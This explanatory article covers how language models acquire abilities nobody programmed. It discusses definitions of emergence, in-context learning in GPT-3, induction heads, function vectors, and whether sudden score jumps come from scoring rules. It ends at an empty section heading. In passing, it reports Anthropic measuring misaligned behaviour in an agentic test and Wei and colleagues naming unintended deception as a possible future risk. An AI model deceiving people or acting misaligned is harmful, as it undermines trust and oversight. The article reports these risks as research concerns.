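# Why AI models have abilities nobody designed into them, and how their workings differ from human thought

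## How a language model is made, and three meanings of "not designed in"

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random, and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, adjusts them little by little until the network predicts text well. Networks trained this way can translate, write working programs and do sums, although the people who built them wrote no code for translation or arithmetic. Researchers understand only part of how that happens, and they use the word "emergent" for several different aspects of it.

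### What engineers decide and what they leave to training

Engineers decide four things: the architecture (which operations the network performs, and in what order), the training data, the objective (the quantity that training should improve) and the procedure that adjusts the weights. Someone who writes a payroll program also writes the rule for income tax and can point to the line that applies it, but a language model has no such line. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives two examples of things that models learn without anyone entering them: that apples grow on trees, and that the verb "bring" needs an object.

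Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model's strategies for solving problems "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, made a similar point at the Vatican, where, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he described such systems as "grown" rather than engineered like bridges or airplanes. The metaphor fits the weights better than it fits the architecture and data, which companies choose with great care.

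The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls the situation "creation without understanding", but qualifies this by noting that people built these networks on purpose and know exactly what each artificial neuron does. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. But nobody can work out in practice from this how billions of weights will behave together. Even the same training procedure can produce different results. In experiments by Summers and Dinneen (2021), which Havlík cites, changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could alter the outcome as much as drawing all the starting weights afresh.

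Several of the later cases involve a part of the architecture called the attention head. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token the network keeps a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a score for each earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to mix the information it brings forward. If the text so far is "The keys that Maria left on the table", a head that gives most of the total share to "keys" supplies the information the network needs to rate "were" as more likely than "was". Engineers decide how many heads there are and what arithmetic they perform, but training sets the weights that determine what each head picks out.

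### Pretraining, one token at a time

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The network reads a stretch of text, say "Water boils at 100", and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text itself supplies the right answer, here "degrees". A quantity called the loss then measures how badly the prediction went:

loss = −log₂ (probability given to the right token)

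If the network gave "degrees" a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. Raise that probability to 1/2 and the loss falls to 1 bit. Certainty would bring it to zero, while a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10 bits, so the heaviest penalties fall on tokens that the network had all but ruled out. Training works on the average over all tokens. Because probabilities multiply along a text and their logarithms add, a lower average loss on a text means exactly that the model gives the whole text a higher probability. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

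Next comes the adjustment. An algorithm named backpropagation works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training procedure then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The cycle then repeats on more text. The correction depends on which token came next and on the probabilities the network gave to that token and the alternatives. It doesn't specify whether the network should make the prediction by memory, grammar or calculation. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer questions.

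Most companies keep their training data private, which makes it hard to check what a model had the chance to learn. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because every stage is open to inspection. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They followed this with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general-knowledge question answering, then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days the larger version needed, on a cluster of 1,024 processors.

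Midtraining complicates the idea that nobody designed a model's abilities into it. The Olmo team included instructions and written-out reasoning during midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. So the team was aiming for mathematical skill through its choice of data, even though no one wrote the procedure the model uses to solve an equation. For most commercial models, outsiders can tell whether anyone wrote the procedure behind an ability, but not whether anyone aimed for the ability.

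### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A base model needs more training before it behaves like an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers still train it to predict the next token, but on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. After fine-tuning, Olmo 3 went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

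In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training text no longer supplies the right next token. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes two separate jobs, a generator that produces the answers and a trainer that updates the weights. The developers also discarded questions that the model already answered too reliably, because when nearly every attempt succeeds, the scores differ too little to learn much from.

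The scores can come from people, AI models or automatic checks. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that at first only people could supply good enough answers and reliable judgements, but that AI models can now supply them too. Mathematics and code can often be scored automatically, for example by comparing the result with a known answer or running the program. These automatic scores depend only on the finished answer, so the model may reach it by any method that works.

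Later training can also change behaviour in situations very different from the training examples. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes fine-tuning Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero in a test where the model had to act by itself, using software tools. Anthropic found this surprising because the training set contained only chats.

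### Why learning to predict text can bring other abilities

Text records what people do, including sums, chess games, programs together with their output, court judgments and quarrels. When a textbook exercise reads "417 + 385 =", addition gives the next token, while knowing how often particular numbers occur in print helps little. In a record of a chess game, the next move depends on where the pieces stand, and the next line of a program's output depends on what the program computes. A network whose weights do something equivalent to the addition, or keep track of the board, will put more probability on the right token and so have a lower loss. Because training favours whatever lowers the loss, it indirectly pushes the model towards reproducing the processes behind the text, without anyone having to list the skills in advance.

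A model could instead memorise, which works well for passages that recur often, but the amount it has to store grows quickly. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table of their sums wouldn't help with any other task.

This shows that a gain is available, but training may not find it, and the gain can be tiny. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a network unable to add gives the right answer a probability of 1/100. Learning to add perfectly would reduce the loss on those tokens from about 6.6 bits to zero, but the average loss over all text would fall by less than 0.0001 bits. An ability that users care about a great deal may therefore barely change the average loss, which is what training reduces.

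We also can't infer from this argument which procedure the network will learn. A lookup table, a rule of thumb and the method taught in school all lower the loss to the extent that they predict tokens correctly. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) notes that ChatGPT at the time produced plausible-looking chess moves that were often illegal. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on a web full of game transcripts, since it had learned enough about chess to predict the transcripts better without learning the rules well enough to play.

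It is just as uncertain how widely a learned procedure works. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that outsiders usually know neither the training data nor the internal mechanism, so they struggle to tell a general skill from memory of similar examples or from a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Several abilities that researchers had announced as emergent later proved fragile. Correct answers alone therefore don't show how general an ability is, and researchers need to either test the model on material unlike its training text or examine the network's internal workings.

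### Three senses of "emergent", and a stricter one

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the word "emergent" from the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877, through the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 paper "More Is Different", to John Hopfield's 1982 work on neural networks. In writing about language models, the word now has at least three meanings, and people easily switch from one to another.

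Sometimes "emergent" means that training did not target the ability. Anthropic uses the word this way in the document that sets out Claude's intended character. It writes that if Claude has internal states that shape its behaviour as emotions would, they are not a deliberate design decision and may be an emergent consequence of training on human data. Anthropic is well placed to know what it intended, but its explanation of how such states might arise is a conjecture, and it presents it as one.

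"Not targeted" is a much weaker claim than "not in the training data", though the two are easily confused. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has shown the stronger claim to be true of any ability. Nobody can check it for a commercial model with undisclosed data, and even with open data there is no good method for finding everything that could have contributed to an answer. A new test question may closely resemble something in the training text without matching it word for word. They add that if "emergent" merely means that the developers were unaware of the relevant data, then training a model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". The criticism is fair, but finding game transcripts in the data would explain only where a model got its chess ability, not what its weights do with a position.

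In its best-known technical use, "emergent" describes an ability that appears suddenly as models grow in size, data and computation. An influential list from 2022 established this usage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the term this way, but it also reports the objection that the jumps may come from how tests score answers.

Other writers mean that nobody predicted the ability. This depends on what forecasters knew, so it can change while the model stays the same. CSET notes that the loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale while scores on individual tasks change less smoothly, and that nobody can forecast an ability they did not think to measure. The three senses do not always apply together. For example, a team may be surprised by the result of selecting data to improve a skill, while a skill that no one aimed at may improve gradually, as predicted.

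In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it but the parts do not. He finds that neither unpredictability nor discontinuity has been shown to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. By this definition, nearly everything a neural network does is emergent, as CSET says, so the definition is little help in distinguishing one ability from another.

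Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which emergence requires a system's parts to become organised so that a new, simpler description predicts its behaviour. An engineer, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, ignoring the position of every molecule. The counterpart in a language model would be a small set of internal variables that explains an ability and lets a researcher ignore the individual weights. A sudden jump in ability does not establish emergence, because a half-written program may also do nothing useful until its last component is in place. Krakauer and colleagues instead look for signs such as compressed representations that the model uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and competence that carries over from one task to others.

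They also think that claims of emergence need stronger evidence for language models than for fluids. Water molecules are all alike and no one trained them, so the structure of a current arises without being put there, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, because they take their structure from a complicated environment. Training sets each weight individually, using an enormous record of human activity, so what looks like reorganisation may have been learned from the text piece by piece. The more of the world language already contains, the weaker the case for emergence becomes. This makes it awkward to claim both that abilities emerge and that they come from learning to predict text, since the second claim is persuasive because the text holds such a rich record.

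Havlík disagrees. He holds that these abilities are genuinely emergent because they belong to the whole network, and no single neuron or layer recognises a cat. He is right about that, but it doesn't meet the stricter demand, because a giant lookup table spread across a million weights wouldn't belong to any single weight either.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has capabilities that exceed any person's, but it cannot adapt a method from one problem to another by analogy. They define intelligence as solving many problems with few ideas and little effort. For example, physicists reused the inverse square law for gravity, electricity and sound. Monkeys and people can both learn certain groupings of symbols by laborious trial and error, but a person who hears the rule in a sentence can form the same pattern of brain activity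 in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had yet shown instruction producing this kind of change in a language model, and they credit such models with emergent capability at best. Because they define intelligence by efficiency, refuting their view would take evidence about how a model reaches its answers and how much it needs in order to learn, not just a high test score.

Berti and colleagues use the stricter sense as their standard and turn it into three checks: whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knows the circuit can predict the behaviour without the individual weights. They say researchers have begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities on the 2022 list remain untested.

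## GPT-3 and learning a task from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is the ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. It is one of the few abilities that researchers have traced, at least in part, to particular components of the network. It became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind.

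### What GPT-3 did with a few examples

At the time, getting a language model to do a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead wrote some solved examples into the prompt, added an unsolved one and let the model continue the text. A "few-shot" prompt held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A "one-shot" prompt held a single example, and a "zero-shot" prompt held only an instruction. One of their tasks was to remove stray symbols from a word. A short prompt for it might look like this (the first line is an example from the paper, and the others follow its format):

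```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g.a/r!d e.n = garden
p!l.e/a s!u.r/e =
```

GPT-3 recovered the right word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues made up the task because such text was unlikely to appear in the training data. The task is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives tokens that average about 0.7 of a word and has to infer which letters they contain.

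OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. On most tasks accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, and the larger models often gained more from examples in the prompt. How much the largest, GPT-3, gained depended on the task. On analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, it scored 54% with no examples and 65% with many. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, examples raised its score from 15% to 30%, but a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 37%. When the task was to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples. When asked to identify words spelled backwards, it got only 0.4% right after a hundred examples.

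Only one of the three meanings of "emergent" fits this case well. Training did not target the ability, since it rewarded only next-token prediction. But GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of it, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test their hunch that a larger model would be better at it. They were right, and on most tasks performance improved gradually with model size.

It is less clear what the examples contribute. In a test called LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that exactly one word is missing, so a model may give much of its probability to longer continuations. Fill-in-the-blank examples show that the answer should be one word. GPT-3's accuracy was 76% with no examples and 86% with several, but only 73% with one, perhaps because one is too few to identify the format. The examples seem to have shown the model what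 kind of answer to give, since it could already answer most passages correctly without them.

Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one from scratch. They place translation near the recognition end, because no one could learn French from ten sentence pairs, and think unscrambling words may be near the learning end. But they could only judge this from GPT-3's answers. Other researchers studied attention heads to find out what the examples do inside a model.

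### Induction heads

The best understood mechanism is the induction head, which completes the pattern A B … A with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads might account for most in-context learning.

Take the text "Mrs Dursley smiled because Mrs", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. "Mrs" is A and "Dursley" is B. Completing the pattern takes two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its attention to the position just before the current one and copies over which token stood there. Each position then carries information about its own token and the one before it:

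| Position | Token | Preceding token, copied by the previous-token head | Same as the current token, "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | yes |
| 3 | smiled | Dursley | no |
| 4 | because | smiled | no |
| 5 (current) | Mrs | because | no |

The induction head is in the later layer. At position 5, it compares the current token, "Mrs", with the preceding token stored at each position. Position 2 matches, so it receives most of the head's attention. The head then copies the token at that position, "Dursley", which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

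This works whatever A and B are, even for a sequence of random tokens that never occurred in training, so the head cannot be relying on stored counts of which words follow which. It also leads to characteristic mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. Olsson and colleagues found that once a model had induction heads, it got better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs".

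"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th. The larger the difference, the more the model gains from the extra text. The paper followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from less than about 0.2 bits to nearly 0.6, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was within the first one or two per cent of training. At 0.6 bits, the right token at position 500 gets about one and a half times the probability of the right token at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump there.

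Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't form ordinary induction heads, because they need the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Such models never developed much in-context learning. The researchers then let each head mix information about the preceding token directly into its attention scores, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

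The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what it contributed. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers switched off the induction heads. Most language models also contain layers that process each token separately. In small models with these layers, the researchers considered the ablation results only suggestive, and they did no ablations on their largest models.

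For larger models, Olsson and colleagues had to rely on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random sequences but also did more abstract matching. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When the model had to supply the number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, even when they had no words in common. So an induction head may match by meaning as well as by spelling. They acknowledge that the case is still circumstantial. They suggest that the abrupt change might be the moment when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, in which case induction heads would be only one of several mechanisms to appear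 then.

Another problem is that their measure of in-context learning doesn't follow the same pattern as few-shot accuracy, the measure that made GPT-3 famous. Few-shot accuracy rises with model size, but their measure was about the same for models of very different sizes. It also stayed at about the same value for the rest of training after the abrupt change. An explanation of one measure may therefore not explain the other.

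### Function vectors

In the GPT-3 experiments, the model had to apply a rule to a new case. A prompt might list countries with their capitals and end with a country not yet listed. The prompt doesn't contain that country's capital, so the model can't simply copy it.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where a model represents the task itself. They first ran the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded the average output of every attention head. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent rule, and the model did worse. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average and measured how far this restored the right answer:

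effect of a head = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

A few heads had large effects across many tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues picked the 10 heads with the largest effects out of 448. For each task, they added up these heads' average outputs to get a single list of numbers, which they called the task's function vector.

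They tested the vectors by adding them to the model's internal activity while it processed a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "The word 'x' means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55% of the time with it.

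Adding a function vector in the last layers has little effect. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector triggers computation in later layers and doesn't contain the answer. They compare it to a function reference in a computer program, which identifies a procedure stored elsewhere.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two candidate explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction and for its function-vector effect. The top 2% of heads by each score were mostly different, with no overlap in seven of the models. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head ranked higher for induction than 90 to 95% of all heads in the same model, so a researcher who switches off induction heads will probably switch off some function-vector heads too.

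When Yin and Steinhardt switched off induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy barely fell. In models with more than a billion parameters, it fell about as much as when they removed heads at random. Switching off function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

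Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because researchers had been using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Induction heads help a model use earlier text to predict later text, and function-vector heads help it identify which task a list of examples demonstrates.

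The two kinds of head also seem to be connected in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined published versions of the open Pythia models, saved at different points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started out as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network find the more useful function-vector mechanism. They leave it to others to test this by suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form.

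*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference. The task consists mostly of finding earlier occurrences of a token, so induction heads ought to matter there. But removing random heads doesn't control for the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found, so some of the damage could come from losing heads that do both jobs.

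*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) applied the method of Todd and colleagues to three Llama 3 models, building function vectors from 100 heads in each. The test with the largest models is in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026). It gave 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, three solved examples and then patterns such as AAABAAA to complete. In every model, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads. It also did far more damage than removing the heads whose activity best matched human brain recordings. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, removing only 125 of its 5,120 heads cut accuracy on multiple-choice versions from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen these heads for their effect on the right answer, so some damage was expected, but it is striking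 that so few heads were enough.

Berti and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, asked for a simple circuit that tracks an ability, changes the behaviour when researchers intervene on it, and lets them predict the behaviour without the individual weights. Induction heads in small models come close to meeting all three criteria. Function vectors meet the first two quite well, but researchers can know that a vector triggers the task of naming capitals without knowing how the later layers find the capital.

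### Why predicting text produces the ability

Learning to use the context lowers a model's average loss far more than learning to add would. Suppose a surname makes up one token in ten million across all the training text, but one in fifty in a particular novel. A model that predicts the name from its overall frequency has a loss of about 23 bits each time it appears. A model that adjusts to the novel reduces this to less than 6 bits, which saves about a third of a bit per token, averaged over the whole book. Almost every document repeats names, technical terms and set phrases that are rare elsewhere, which helps explain why the overall loss curve has a bump when induction heads form.

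Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, that in-context learning appears when items in the training data come in bursts, as a surname often does, and when there are many kinds of item that are each rare. It is stronger when an item's meaning changes from one context to another. Storing a fixed answer in the weights works well when every item is common and always means the same thing, but under these other conditions it is more useful to read the answer off the surrounding text.

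Language has many of both kinds of item. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Chan and colleagues found that a single model trained on data distributed this way could learn some things in its weights and others from context. The same kinds of data produced in-context learning in transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, but not in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary.

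Another explanation starts from the variety of tasks in the training text. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, list it among the existing theories as Bayesian inference over hidden tasks. The idea is that pretraining leaves the model with something like a set of possible tasks and a sense of how common each one is. The examples in a prompt then make some tasks more probable than others:

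probability of a task, given the examples ∝ how common the task is × how well it predicts the examples

Suppose that repeating a word is three times as common as giving its plural. The example "sheep → sheep" fits both tasks equally well, so repetition remains three times as likely. The next example is "mouse → mice". If "mice" has a probability of 0.9 under the plural task and 0.001 under the repetition task, the plural task is now 300 times as likely as repetition. To predict the next token well in text full of lists, tables and exercises, a network must behave approximately as if it made this calculation, though it need not do so explicitly.

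Some of the figures from Todd and colleagues fit this account. When they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that countries were paired with the wrong capitals, GPT-J still got 39% of the questions right, compared with 5.5% when it had no examples. A model can't learn from a shuffled list which capital belongs to which country, but the list is still good evidence that the task is about capitals. One would expect this result if the examples mainly help the model identify a task it can already do, but a simpler process that picks up the format and type of answer would also produce it.

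There is also a limit to what any learner can infer from examples alone. Alpay and Alakkad calculate it exactly for a family of simple rules. With three switches, for example, a hidden rule determines which switches count, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of those are on. There are eight possible rules, and each example shows a random setting of the switches together with the answer. The formula gives a 33% chance that three examples are enough to single out the rule, 79% for five and over 99% for ten. A model that reliably gets the rule from fewer examples must already have expectations about which rules are likely, and in the Bayesian account those expectations come from pretraining.

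Whether the ability lasts through training is less settled. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cites a paper by Singh and colleagues titled *The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers*. The findings of Chan and colleagues suggest one way the ability could fade. If the same items keep recurring with the same meanings, the network can gradually store the answers in its weights and then gain little from reading them in the context. But the language models described above showed no such decline. The measure used by Olsson and colleagues held steady until the end of training, and few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising. Ordinary text contains so many rare items and items with shifting meanings that reading the context may always help.

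### A person shown the same examples

Learning from a few examples used to be a standard contrast between people and machines. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that researchers took the poor few-shot performance of older systems as evidence that people quickly build a model of a new situation from what they already know, while machines only match patterns. Language models now do well on few-shot tests, so that argument no longer works in its original form. Their success doesn't show that they learn the way people do, because induction is a kind of pattern matching that can do more than many people expected.

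GPT-3 scored 65% on the SAT analogies, compared with an average of 57% among college applicants, but its failures look less human. Anyone who can spell would understand the backwards-word task after one or two examples and could then do it slowly but reliably, whereas GPT-3 failed after a hundred. People also bring a great deal of earlier learning to any new task, and Brown and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch in such situations either. It is therefore hard to separate recognising a task from learning it, in people as well as in GPT-3.

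Krakauer and colleagues knew of no demonstration that instruction can reorganise a language model's activity as quickly as it does a person's. A few examples in a prompt do have a related effect. They produce an internal state, called a function vector, that switches the model to a different task, and researchers can transfer that state to another prompt. But the model's weights could already handle the tasks in those experiments, such as plurals, capitals and French words. Looking for a function vector for a rule that could not have appeared in the training data would give a more informative comparison with people.

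The clearest difference from human learning is that GPT-3 doesn't retain the skill. Someone who has removed stray symbols from a hundred words will still know how to do it tomorrow, but the examples in a prompt don't change GPT-3's weights, so its accuracy falls back to 8% if the next prompt doesn't include them.

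## Sudden jumps in test scores and the attempt to forecast them

GPT-3's accuracy rose gradually with model size on most tests, but on three-digit addition it rose abruptly. According to figures that Krakauer and colleagues quote, the version with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The first two scores gave little reason to expect the third. Researchers still argue about whether such jumps are real and whether anyone can forecast them.

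### The 2022 definition and the list of 137 abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the tests they collected, scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. They put GPT-3's threshold at 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and at 175 billion for four and five digits.

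These thresholds depend on the model series as well as the task. On a mixed arithmetic test, Google's LaMDA models rose clearly above zero only at 68 billion parameters, while GPT-3 did so at 13 billion. On 14 other tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat guessing, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason, but testing every difference between the models would have required too much computation.

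Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* listed every case he knew of. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, supplied 67 of them. Another 51 were subjects in MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on topics from law to astronomy. Seven came from individual papers, and the other 12 were methods, such as asking the model to write out its reasoning, that helped only larger models. The entries vary a lot in breadth. "Word sorting" and "Swahili English proverbs" each count as one ability, and so does "Professional Law".

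The MMLU entries also show that the list is weak evidence that abilities appear suddenly. For 44 of the 51 subjects, the evidence is that DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters scored above chance. The next smaller Chinchilla model had 7 billion, and nobody had measured anything in between. A subject would have made the list whether its scores rose steadily across that tenfold gap or jumped.

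Still, the finding alarmed people who try to forecast AI, because it meant that repeated failures by smaller models might not help them predict what the next one could do. Wei and colleagues give an example of a wrong guess by experts. GPT-3 had failed Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design and suggested training one that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computation. Dangerous skills could appear just as unexpectedly, and Wei and colleagues mention unintended deception and the writing of harmful content as risks that might appear in future models.

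### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An addition usually counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose that an answer has five tokens and that the model gets each of them right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

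probability that the whole answer is right = p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

| Probability that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

On a test that requires every token to be correct, a model whose per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 goes from almost always failing to passing more often than not. If researchers count wrong tokens instead, the same model improves in proportion to p, with no jump. Since p depends directly on the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow, a smooth improvement in prediction can look like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens aren't really independent, but the curves they get by assuming independence look much like the published ones.

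The formula also makes GPT-3's addition scores look less strange. If each digit of a three-digit answer were one token, models that got 1%, 8% and 80% of whole answers right would be getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The second model is roughly twice the size of the first, but the third is more than thirteen times the size of the second, so a steady improvement would look like a leap between the last two.

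Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct each of the same answers. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

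They also found that small models had looked worse than they were because the tests had too few questions. A model that gets each of five tokens right 30% of the time will produce a perfect answer about once in 400 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. When the researchers generated more questions, every model in the family did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

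For BIG-Bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published results. It examined which scoring rules had produced the jumps on tasks that Wei's team had marked as emergent. Only four of the 39 rules had produced any, and two of these accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was exact match, the all-or-nothing rule for written answers. The other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a zero into a one. BIG-Bench scores many tasks in several ways, and the other rules seldom showed a jump on the same tasks, which suggests that these two rules don't dominate just because they are common.

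Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately in image-recognition networks, which were not known for sudden abilities. A small network that reads handwritten digits improved at an ordinary pace as they enlarged it, but an "emergent" ability appeared when they gave credit only for reading a whole group of digits correctly. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, published an account of the work with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That claim goes well beyond the paper, in which Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the earlier examples may be a product of how people analysed them.

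The smooth measure is also of little use to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, even if the model has become better at the other digits. For the customer, the all-or-nothing score is realistic, and a jump in it is a real change in what the model can be used for.

Converting the smooth measure into the score that matters is hard too, because small errors in the measure become large errors in the score. For an answer of 50 tokens, the formula gives a 36% chance that the whole answer is right if each token is right 98% of the time, 61% at 99% and 95% at 99.9%. A forecaster who is wrong by one percentage point about the tokens can therefore be wrong by 25 points or more about the answers. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice one wrong step in a calculation often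 spoils the steps after it.

### Jumps that remain when the scoring changes

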